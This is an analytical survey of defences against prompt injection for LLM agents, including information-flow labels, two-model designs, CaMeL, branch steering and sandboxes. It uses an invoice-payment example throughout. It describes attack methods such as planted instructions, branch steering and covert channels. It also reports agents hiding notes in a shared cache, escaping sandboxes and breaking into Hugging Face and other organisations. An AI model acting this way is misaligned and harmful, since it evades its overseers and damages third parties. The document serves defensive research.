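Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, seems to have the strongest results of 2026. In FIDES, the planner isn't given the rules, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then be unable to act. Prudentia gives the planner the labels and the rules for each tool. Before opening a variable, the planner is supposed to explain why it needs to and which actions will follow. It can then ask the user to endorse the text, or open it without endorsement if no restricted action will follow.

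In the comparison below, the ordinary agent asks a person before every consequential action, and the other three ask only when a check fails. All four use GPT-5 on AgentDojo.

| Agent | Tasks completed without asking anyone | Tasks completed with any number of questions | Questions over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
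| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

This is a fairer way to judge label checks than comparing them with an agent that nobody supervises. If a company would otherwise require a person to approve every payment, labels can save work as well as prevent attacks. People may also review requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, since Claude Code's users paid less attention as the number of requests grew.

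The improvement depends on a model that plans well. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without help than FIDES, 42.5% against 50.3%. A bad plan does not weaken the checks, though, because ordinary code enforces them. Prudentia needs more computation than FIDES. On banking tasks with o4-mini, it processed about 32,000 input tokens on average, compared with about 5,400 for FIDES.

Kolluri and colleagues idealised the human reviewer in their test, assuming that a person would approve legitimate actions and stop any that came from an attack. Endorsing a long email takes one question, as does approving a single payment, but the email requires more care.

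### The three invoices, label by label

In case B, the florist's email is untrusted, and only the user and the florist may read it. The mailbox contains mail from many people, so only the user may read all of it, and forwarding it to an outside address breaks the permitted-flow rule. If the planner has read the planted instruction, its decision to forward is also untrusted. The harness therefore blocks the message under either rule, however the attacker words the instruction. If the email's text were hidden in a variable, the planner would not receive the instruction.

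Labels don't distinguish case A from case C, because in both the account number comes from an email and is untrusted. A policy that checks only the decision to pay allows both the payment to the florist and the payment to the thief, while one that also requires a trusted account number blocks both.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured how many tasks an agent can still complete under the stricter policy. Their system writes a complete plan before it runs any tool, follows both explicit and implicit flows through the plan, and rejects it if untrusted data would influence an action that requires trusted data. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from legitimate tasks that needed a value from an outside source, as in the florist's invoice example.

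Endorsement offers a way out if it relies on something other than the email. The harness could endorse an account number automatically when it matches the list of confirmed payees, and apply the usual limit to the amount. For a florist already on that list, the three policies give these results:

| Case | Only the decision must be trusted | The account number must be trusted too | Matching account numbers are endorsed |
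|---|---|---|---|
| A: genuine invoice | Florist paid | Payment blocked | Florist paid |
| B: instruction to forward the mailbox | Mailbox stays put, florist paid | Mailbox stays put, payment blocked | Mailbox stays put, florist paid |
| C: thief's account number | Thief paid | Payment blocked | Payment blocked |

The last policy succeeds in all three cases because the list supplies a fact that isn't in the email. For a new florist, the user still has to check the number outside the email, for example by calling a phone number found elsewhere. Endorsing the whole email because it looks right would also mark the thief's number as trusted.

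### What labels miss

A trust label records where data came from, but a trusted source can be wrong. If a thief persuades a bookkeeper to change the florist's entry on the list of confirmed payees, the false number is labelled trusted and the payment goes through. Kolluri and colleagues' guarantee does not cover attacks through trusted sources or the model's own mistakes. For example, an assistant can confuse two confirmed florists and pay the wrong one without breaking any label rule.

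Untrusted text can also do damage without causing a forbidden action. Costa and colleagues note that a planted instruction could make the separate model return an empty summary, which the planner would then send on. They also treat replies to the user as harmless, so their checks would not stop the assistant from repeating a false claim that the florist's bill has gone to a debt collector.

Labels can get lost when an agent stores data for later. In a test in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an agent saved a confidential forecast in its memory and put it in a report three days later. FIDES missed the connection because its labels were lost when the first session ended. Girrens and Wang avoid this by storing each label with its data. If the assistant saves an invoice on Monday and the user says "pay it" on Tuesday, the account number is still labeled untrusted.

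Finally, data can leave by routes that the labels don't cover. FIDES guarantees only that secrets don't flow out explicitly, so someone who can see the order of the agent's tool calls might still infer something from its choices, as the florist could from the cancelled flowers. The guarantee also doesn't cover the timing of calls or the length of network packets. Denning's model also excluded covert channels, such as a program signalling a secret through the load it puts on a shared computer.

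## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

FIDES gives untrusted text to a separate model that has no tools. Willison (2023) proposed the same division two years earlier in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Willison doubted that anyone could soon make a model reliably ignore planted instructions, and asked what kind of assistant would be safe without that ability. A model that reads untrusted text should have no tools that an attacker could misuse. If it also sees private data, it should not produce links or images, because even displaying an image can send data to the server that hosts it. A single model under these rules could do very little for its user, so Willison proposed using two.

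### Two models and a controller

The privileged model receives the user's request and holds the tools, but never sees outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools, and the design assumes that it may obey anything it reads. Ordinary software called the controller, which would be part of the harness, passes results between them as named variables. In case B, where the florist's email also contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, the steps would be:

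1. The controller gives the privileged model the request, "pay the florist's invoice that came this morning".
2. The privileged model writes a call to search the mail and store the result as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller runs the search and stores the florist's email, including the planted instruction. It tells the privileged model only that `$VAR1` now has a value.
4. The privileged model asks for the account number and the amount in `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the email's text into the question and sends it to the quarantined model.
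5. The quarantined model reads the planted instruction. Even if it obeys, it can only write text. The controller stores whatever it writes as `$VAR2` and `$VAR3`.
6. The privileged model writes a payment call with those two names, and the controller fills in the values.

Nothing the quarantined model does can cause the mailbox to be forwarded. If it writes "forward the mailbox" where an account number should be, the payment fails and the user's bill goes unpaid.

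This protection works only while the controller keeps the quarantined model's output out of the privileged model's context. Willison allows much the same exception as FIDES, for answers from a fixed list, once ordinary code has checked them. Passing the output through another model doesn't make it safe, because a planted instruction can make a model repeat the instruction in its answer.

Willison calls the solution "pretty bad". Developers have to maintain the separation in every feature they add, and one mistake can undo it. The privileged model treats the user's request as trusted, so an attacker can also give it instructions by persuading the user to paste text into the request. Or the attacker could use a summary from the quarantined model to persuade the user to copy private data to the attacker's website.

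### What each design pattern gives up

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) compare the two-model design with five others in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so they design agents for narrower jobs. In all six designs, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

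| Pattern | Restriction | What planted text can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model never reads it | Tasks that depend on a result or need an unlisted action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the details of a planned call, such as the body of an email | Choosing the next step from what it finds |
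| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document sorted wrongly | Tasks that nobody can split up by document |
| Two models | The model with tools never sees outside text | Make the other model return a false value | Planning based on what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program before any outside text arrives | Supply false values to the program | Handling anything the program doesn't provide for |
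| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Distort the search made from the message, but not the wording of the answer | Answers that take account of the rest of the message |

Context minimisation mainly guards against the user, such as a customer trying to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount. Map-reduce is named after a method for processing large collections of data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an agent that must find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file for an invoice, and another model sends the files that contain one. An attacker can still get a malicious file sent to accounts, but could have done the same by writing a convincing invoice.

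The protection a pattern gives is limited by how strict its restrictions are. If an assistant has committed to a plan with two harmless-looking commands, one that finds files and one that moves them, planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the quarantined model convert outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a commentary that shares their paper's title, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, wonders whether even that is safe, since a function's name could be worded like an instruction to delete files.

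How much this separation limits a system also depends on the job. An email assistant loses little by planning first, because outside messages should rarely decide which actions it takes. A coding agent that sees only a list of functions loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used machine-checked proofs to study when a fixed plan prevents leaks. The proofs compare an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if

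$$\text{Leaks}(\text{agent}) \subseteq \text{Leaks}(\text{reference})$$

Suppose a user has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who injects the instruction "send your calendar" gets nothing they couldn't get by asking for a meeting, so the agent passes. If an injection can also extract a password reset code, which the agent would never send under the plan, the agent fails.

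Dongol proved that every plan is secure in this sense if the monitor permanently withdraws all the tools an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies. Withdrawing the tools later is not enough. If the agent reads the email, then a secret, and only then loses its mail tool, an injection can make it send a message before the tool is withdrawn.

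Under this rule, however, an invoice assistant could no longer pay the florist after reading the florist's email. The two-model design avoids this problem by having one model read the email and giving the payment tool only to the other, which never reads it.

### A correct plan with a false value

In case C, the email gives the right amount but a thief's account number. The privileged model plans to find the invoice, extract the account number and amount, and make the payment, as the user wanted. The quarantined model copies the number accurately. The money goes to the thief even though neither model followed an attacker's instructions or made a mistake in its own job.

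The separation even removes a possible safeguard. The privileged model receives only `$VAR2`, so it can't detect that the account number differs from last month's, and the plan has to include that comparison from the start.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) acknowledges a closely related flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind found in the two-model design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, using the address in the meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes plants an instruction that makes the quarantined model return a different address. The plan is still correct, but the document goes to the attacker. Dongol writes that an injection in such a system cannot add a call and "can only make an answer wrong", after which the plan uses that answer.

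DeepMind's system, CaMeL, adds a check on the values. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from, as the labels in FIDES do. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. For example, the policy could allow emails to a trusted address without asking the user, but require asking before an email goes to any other address.

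A simple hand-written policy can be both too strict and too loose. Xiang and colleagues discuss CaMeL's rule for a payment tool, which roughly requires that the recipient come only from the user and be allowed to see all the payment details. If the user asks the assistant to pay a bill sent from a certain email address, the rule blocks the payment because the account number comes from the bill, just as the strictest label policy does in case A. If the user instead asks to pay Joe back for flowers he bought at a particular shop, the rule allows the recipient, but the assistant may look up the price online, so a false price planted on a web page could raise the payment without breaking the rule.

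### When the environment surprises the plan

CaMeL's plan depends only on the user's request and stays the same throughout the task. Xiang and colleagues mainly object that such a plan can fail even without an attack. They describe an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. It plans to request the data from a particular address, but the service has retired that address and returns the error "410 Gone". A useful agent would read the current documentation, switch to the new address and adapt to any change in the data format. An agent that cannot revise its plan may repeat the failed request and never finish.

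The developer could have included a step for this error. The other example, a coding agent that has to run a program's tests and fix the ones that fail, is harder to prepare for. The steps are easy to list (run the tests, read the failure log, change the code), but the right change depends on the contents of the log. One failure might come from a loop that runs once too often, another from two parts of the program using the same data at the same time. Each repair can alter the next failure, so the agent has to keep deciding what to do based on text it had not seen when it started.

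Even paying a florist can require this. A plan to extract the account number from the florist's email fails if the email only links to the invoice, although the user would expect the assistant to open the link.

A planner can anticipate some of the surprises an agent will encounter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* tested fixed plans on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner wrote branches for common situations, such as a cookie banner or a click that had no effect. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the design retained up to 57% of the ordinary agent's performance when one success in five attempts was enough, and 28% on a single attempt. That is a large loss, but much smaller than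 one might expect with a planner that never sees the screen.

### What AgentDojo scores leave out

AgentDojo hardly tests the objection. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a change of plan, the count that Xiang and colleagues cite. A typical task is to pay a bill in a named file. The agent can tell from the request alone that it will have to read the file and then send money. A defence can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan, and the benchmark barely measures how much that would hinder the agent in less predictable work. This affects the results for CaMeL most directly, but also those for Progent and FIDES.

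AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions in outside text, so a defence loses little on this benchmark by ignoring all of them. On a real checkout page, the agent needs to follow an instruction such as "please log in first", even though it comes from an untrusted source.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks that each require replanning and include at least one helpful outside instruction. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. The table shows their results with GPT-4o, except for Meta's SecAlign, which is a separate model based on Llama 3.3.

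| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool filter, which chooses the tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which can revise its plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta's SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models tested, so its perfect security score means little. Progent can update its rules during a task, but it had difficulty choosing the right permissions from a larger set of tools and blocked most of the useful ones. SecAlign, a model-level defence, stayed useful but let through far more attacks than the system-level defences.

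These numbers are skewed in the other direction. Li and colleagues selected tasks that need replanning, so the results don't show how often real users would ask for such tasks. The zero for CaMeL may also partly reflect missing policies. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark study, left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because CaMeL would need extensive policies for each group of tasks. Fixed plans seem to work for predictable tasks and fail badly at open-ended ones, and AgentDojo seems to test mostly predictable tasks.

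Such benchmarks also cover a narrow range of attacks. Xiang and colleagues point out that most are designed to trigger a tool call quite unlike the one the user wanted. An attack that changes a payment from $100 to $1,000, or replaces an account number as in case C, is harder to detect, and a low attack success rate on these benchmarks is little evidence that a system would stop it.

### Branches that an attacker can choose

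Adding branches makes a plan more flexible, but it can also let outside text determine which branch runs. Suppose the invoice assistant's plan is to use the account number on file unless the florist's email gives new bank details, and to use the new details if it does. A thief only has to write that the details have changed. This selects the second branch without giving the assistant any instructions, even though the planner wrote both branches before seeing any outside text.

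*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this branch steering. A fixed plan guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning the agent can take only the steps in the plan, in the order and under the conditions the planner set. It doesn't protect the values that decide whether a condition is true. The researchers tried checking the reading model's reports with other models or against the page's underlying code, but attacks still got through.

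Dongol proved that an agent can leak private data when its plan branches on the quarantined model's answer, even though the values carry labels. This is called an implicit flow. An observer can infer the data from the action the agent takes, as a cancelled flower order can reveal a test result. Labels on the variables don't prevent this leak unless they also cover the choice of branch.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured how often steering succeeds on tasks such as bank transfers. Steering succeeded in 94.4% of attacks on an ordinary agent and 89.5% of attacks on a plain two-model agent, so separating the models barely helped. Before the agent reads anything, the paper's own system, COBRA, sets limits for each branch, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. No attack succeeded against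 COBRA, and it kept 97% of the two-model agent's usefulness on tasks without an attack.

Zingrillo and colleagues designed the benchmark around the parts of their own system, so the zero may not hold for other attacks. The approach is still sensible because it makes the worst branch less harmful rather than relying on the agent to always pick the right one. But the planner has to know the limits in advance. COBRA asks the user when a task needs an important value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, so a new florist's account number is still a weak point.

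### Letting the planner read again

The remaining option is to tell the planner what happened and let it make a new plan. In the billing example, it could read the documentation, find the new address and continue. But an attacker who can edit the page with the new address can list a different server there. The planner would then be reading untrusted text while it has access to the tools, which the two-model design was meant to prevent.

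It's hard to write a simple rule that separates the two announcements, since both propose replacing one address with another. Xiang and colleagues still conclude that general-purpose agents need this channel from the reading model to the planning model, and they treat securing it as an open research problem. They would have a tightly restricted model judge proposed changes to the plan.

DRIFT uses a partly open channel. It plans from the user's request, has one model decide whether to accept changes to the plan, and has another remove suspicious instructions from what the agent reads. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o with DRIFT completed a little over half as many tasks as it did with no defence, and fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded. However, those attacks used a standard template, and Xiang and colleagues warn that an attacker who adapts to DRIFT might still mislead its models.

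Developers can also reopen the channel without noticing. Many agents hand the reading to a sub-agent, which returns a summary or a few facts. Anthropic warns in its article on containment that the main agent may trust this output more than a raw tool result because it came from "us". Suppose the sub-agent that reads the florist's email reports, "Invoice checked. The florist also needs a copy of this month's mail for their records." The main agent might have treated that request as suspicious in a stranger's email, but here it appears to be one of the sub-agent's own findings.

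The harness should keep the email's untrusted label on the summary, like anything else drawn from the email. The word "checked" adds information only if the sub-agent compared the invoice with something the sender could not change, such as the list of confirmed payees.

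## Sandboxes and what isolation achieves

A program that an agent starts can open files and network connections without another tool call, so checks on tool calls may miss most of what it does. A sandbox limits what the program can access.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to let a program work on private data without letting it pass the data on. In his example, a customer runs a service, which is a program that belongs to someone else. Wrong results give the customer evidence that the service did its job badly, but the customer will usually not notice if it leaks the data to its owner.

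Lampson sorts the ways out into three kinds of channel:

| Channel | Lampson's example | A similar leak from the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The service writes the data to a file that its owner can read later | The assistant saves private mail in a folder that an outsider can open |
| Legitimate | The service hides the data in its bill, which the owner has to see | The assistant puts private text in the payment reference, which the florist has to see |
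| Covert | The service slows the computer down in a pattern that another program can detect | The assistant signals a fact by the hour at which it pays |

Storage channels can be hard to recognise. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. On such a system, a service that can only read files could signal a 1 by holding a file open and a 0 by closing it, and its owner's program could read the signal by trying to open the same file for writing. With two more files to mark when each bit is ready and when it has arrived, the service can send any amount of data.

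Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on AI agents that found a storage channel between their separate sandboxes. The agents left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, a store of downloaded software, and these instructions changed what the other agents did.

A program that never calls any other program cannot leak data, but it can hardly do anything useful, since even reading a disk involves the operating system. Lampson therefore lets a confined program call other programs if they are trusted or are confined themselves. The confined program must also keep no memory between calls, or it could store a customer's data during one call and leak it during a later one.

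For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposes masking, in which the customer decides what goes into them. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the service could refuse the job if it did not accept the amount. The operating system would have to hide the service's effect on the computer's speed, for example by slowing it down or adding meaningless disk activity. Lampson expected this to be inefficient and suggested a less wasteful option, accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. According to slides from Purdue University, a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner concluded that closing storage and legitimate channels reduces performance only slightly, but closing covert ones reduces it by an unreasonable amount.

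An agent can send hidden information through the timing of its requests, the size of its outputs and its choice between equally good ways to phrase a summary. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes sending requests at fixed times, padding outputs to fixed sizes and, for sensitive work, restricting wording to templates. The design aims only to limit how much information an agent can send in these ways and to make these channels easier to monitor.

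Narrow channels may still be dangerous. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting how much information escapes does not limit the harm. Suppose the invoice assistant can freely choose the pence in a payment. That gives 100 possible values, or about 6.6 bits per payment. Leaking a megabyte of mail would take more than a million payments, but a single bit could reveal to an outsider whether the user's medical test was positive. A capable agent working with the receiver could pick out the most damaging bit, which an ordinary program is not designed to do.

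The argument holds only if sender and receiver agree on what the bit stands for. Schroeder de Witt thinks common knowledge can often settle its meaning, and in a prompt injection attack the planted text could specify it. Limiting the rate still works against harms that need a lot of data, such as the theft of a whole mailbox.

### What each layer isolates

A program can calculate on its own, but it has to make a system call to the operating system for anything else, such as opening a file or using the network (Krzyzanowski, *Application Sandboxing*, 2020). The kernel is the part of the operating system that handles these calls. Sandboxes differ largely in how much of the kernel a program shares with the rest of the computer.

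| Layer | What it isolates | What it shares with the outside |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The files and network connections that its rules put out of reach | The kernel |
| Container | The program's view of files, other programs and the network | The kernel |
| Container with gVisor | The same, and direct access to the computer's own kernel | The processor, and the few system calls that gVisor makes itself |
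| Virtual machine | A complete operating system with its own kernel | The processor, and the software that runs the virtual machine |
| Control of outgoing traffic | Every network address that is not on an approved list | Whatever the approved addresses offer |

A process sandbox runs a program on the ordinary system but restricts its system calls with rules such as "write only inside this folder". The rules have to suit the program, and some programs depend on system calls so broad that safe rules for them are hard to write. A container gives the program its own set of files and its own list of running programs. Both methods share the host system's kernel, so a serious flaw in the kernel can let a program break out.

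gVisor, an open-source project, puts a second kernel between the program and the real one. If the program asks for its own process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table and never passes the question on. An attacker would need to exploit flaws in both kernels, and the two share no code. A virtual machine also has two kernels, but it takes up more memory and has to start a whole operating system.

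A sandbox that several users share can carry contamination from one to the next, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a new sandbox for every session, which amounts to Lampson's rule against memory. Start-up time therefore affects security, because sandboxes that start quickly are easier to replace. *Tracekit Box* (2026) runs each job in its own small virtual machine, which starts in a few hundred milliseconds at most.

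Virtual machines have flaws too. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses a tester's warning that an off-the-shelf virtual machine won't contain an agent skilled at hacking. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, assume that the agent will take over its virtual machine, so they put the software that checks files, network requests and passwords in a second one. The processor's hardware and a small layer of trusted software keep the two apart. In tests on a development board, file operations and short network messages slowed by less than 15%, while network bandwidth fell by half or more.

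None of these layers helps much if the agent can send data anywhere. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox has to isolate both files and the network. Without network isolation, a hijacked agent can send out anything it can read, and without file isolation, it can change files outside the sandbox to gain unrestricted network access. A proxy running outside the sandbox usually controls traffic by allowing connections only to approved addresses.

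The proxy can also hide passwords from the agent. In Tracekit Box, the agent holds only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real password in requests to the right address. The proxy also removes the password from the replies. But a hijacked agent can still use the account.

A sandbox also has to work as its owners believe it does. In July 2026, as Willison recounts, Anthropic found that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner. This happened in six of 141,006 test runs. CoSAI recommends checking before every run that the network and file limits work.

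### Three products with different boundaries

In May 2026, Anthropic compared the sandboxes in three of its products. The designs differ mainly in how much the agent needs to access and how well the user can judge the agent's actions.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where programs run | In a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | In a process sandbox on the user's computer | In a virtual machine on the user's computer |
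| What they can reach | Files from the current session | Most files to read, the project folder to change | The folder the user has chosen |
| What the user has to judge | Nothing | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Which folder and which connections to add |

The container in claude.ai lasts for one session and has no access to the user's computer, so a hijacked agent can do little damage there. The design protects Anthropic's servers and isolates customers from one another, which is standard practice for a company that runs other people's code.

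Claude Code needs access to the user's files and programs to be useful. Its first version let the agent read freely but asked the user for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Most of its users are developers, who can read a shell command and tell what it would do. Anthropic later added the process sandbox, which blocks network access by default.

Office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Cowork relies on a fixed boundary. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command, so a tired user or a persuasive planted instruction could get a command run outside the sandbox. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception.

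In that version, the agent couldn't respond at all when the virtual machine failed to start, even to help fix the problem. Anthropic moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine and left inside only the programs the agent runs. It also moved out the connectors that link the agent to other software, partly because some of them have to work with programs on the computer itself. The company thinks moving the loop weakened security only slightly, because the virtual machine still restricts the programs inside it. But actions taken through a connector no longer pass through the virtual machine.

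### Why approval decays

The approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests had risen from 93% to 97% by August 2026. A high rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the requests, because most were probably harmless. Anthropic reported an experiment that month that gives better evidence of whether people read them. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

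Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. These caveats do not explain the drop within a session as easily, because the early and late requests came up in the same artificial setting.

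Users can easily get into the habit of approving requests without reading them. If 99 requests out of 100 are harmless, approval is nearly always the right answer, and reading each one interrupts other work. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point switched permission checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

People pay more attention to plans than to single permission requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Plans come up less often and are about the user's own goals, which probably makes them easier to judge. Experienced users seem to move towards this kind of supervision on their own. They let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often.

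The process sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, so a session that once produced 50 would produce about 8. Fewer requests are needed because the sandbox limits in advance what a program can do. If a program can change only the project folder, the user doesn't have to approve each change, since the worst outcome is losing that folder, and a backup can limit that loss. Anthropic didn't report whether users read the remaining requests more carefully.

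### When the user passes on the attack

Even an attentive user can unknowingly pass an attacker's instructions to a model. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful request. The request looked like routine work from a colleague, but one step was to send login credentials from the employee's computer to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

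Anthropic concludes that only controls in the agent's environment could have stopped the credential theft. Its model-level defences compare an agent's actions with what the user wants, and here the user had asked for every step. The company says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach, or a proxy that blocked connections to the unknown server, would have prevented the theft without anyone having to recognise it.

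All 25 runs used the same request, so they show that this attack worked reliably but don't give a general success rate. The word "only" is also slightly too strong, because a control can block sending credentials to strangers no matter who asks. Auto mode has since added a category of such actions, which its classifier is meant to block even when the user requests them.

A classifier still misses some cases. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, 5.7% got through. Willison describes a later attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says it works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked Claude's command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access.

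### What isolation costs

The claude.ai container is the safest of Anthropic's three designs but also the least useful, because an assistant in it has no lasting workspace and can't open its user's files. Adding access means deciding again what is safe. In its article on auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network or the user's computer breaks the isolation.

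Isolation also hides the agent's activity from the people defending the computer. Many companies install security software that monitors running programs for signs of an attack. That software can't inspect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears as a single process. A gVisor sandbox looks much the same from outside, according to gVisor's *Resource Model*. Anthropic lets administrators collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A company that needs to detect attacks as they happen may therefore have to choose between isolating the agent and monitoring it live.

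The parts that failed at Anthropic were mostly ones it had written itself. The virtual machine software, gVisor and the system-call filters all worked, but the company's own proxy let stolen files through to an approved address. Well-funded attackers have spent years attacking mature components, and the developers have fixed the flaws those attacks exposed. A handful of incidents at one company is weak evidence, but the advice to use standard parts and review custom ones most carefully seems sound. That advice doesn't help when an agent can escape through a service it is supposed to use. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their sandbox through a flaw in an internal service that, The Stack reports, they had deliberately been given access to.

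### The invoice assistant in a sandbox

Suppose the invoice assistant runs in a virtual machine with one folder, no passwords, and a proxy that allows connections only to the user's mail service and bank. In case A, the assistant pays the florist, because it can reach both services.

In case B, the planted instruction asks the assistant to forward the mailbox to an outside address. The proxy would block an attempt to upload the mail straight to the attacker's server. But forwarding goes through the user's own mail service, which the assistant has to reach to find the invoice. That service's address is approved, so the proxy lets the request through. If the mail tool is a connector outside the virtual machine, as in Cowork, the request doesn't pass through the sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that sandboxing works only if every relevant effect passes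 through the sandbox.

In case C, the payment to the thief is an ordinary request to the user's own bank, so the sandbox makes no difference.

The sandbox would help if the attack were in the attachment. An invoice file can contain code that takes over the program that opens it. In the virtual machine, the hijacked program could damage one folder, but there would be no passwords for it to steal and it could not contact the attacker's server.

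*Sandlock* (2026) explains why a tighter sandbox wouldn't solve cases B and C. A single legitimate step often needs private data, untrusted text and network access together, so one sandbox can't keep them apart. Airlock provides stronger isolation but has the same limit, since Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorised services from its guarantees. CoSAI distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. This distinction applies to the gym agent, which didn't need to leave a sandbox to cancel the stranger's booking.

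In Lampson's terms, the mail service and the bank are legitimate channels. His remedy for such channels was masking, in which the customer decides what goes into them. A capability for one payment to the florist's confirmed account does roughly this, since it fixes the recipient and limits the amount before the assistant reads anything. Withholding the capability to send mail closes the mail channel. Paying a new florist safely is harder, because the user may have no reliable source for the account number, whereas the customer in Lampson's example could work out the bill from published prices.

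## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox during a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent in this benchmark gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but many got around both restrictions. Hundreds took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for help with the test.

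OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, together with a longer technical report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

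### Eight weeks from first sighting to response

The agents could install software packages from an internal service. They used this service to escape and to leave notes for other agents to read. OpenAI calls the result a message board.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
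| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | Responders traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | The security team rebuilt it, which erased the board, and testing resumed |
| 8 July | Got online again and started a new board | The test continued |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | The test continued |
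| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face |

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents in the test were using the package service as a message board. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or see why it mattered, according to OpenAI's technical report. They fixed the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume.

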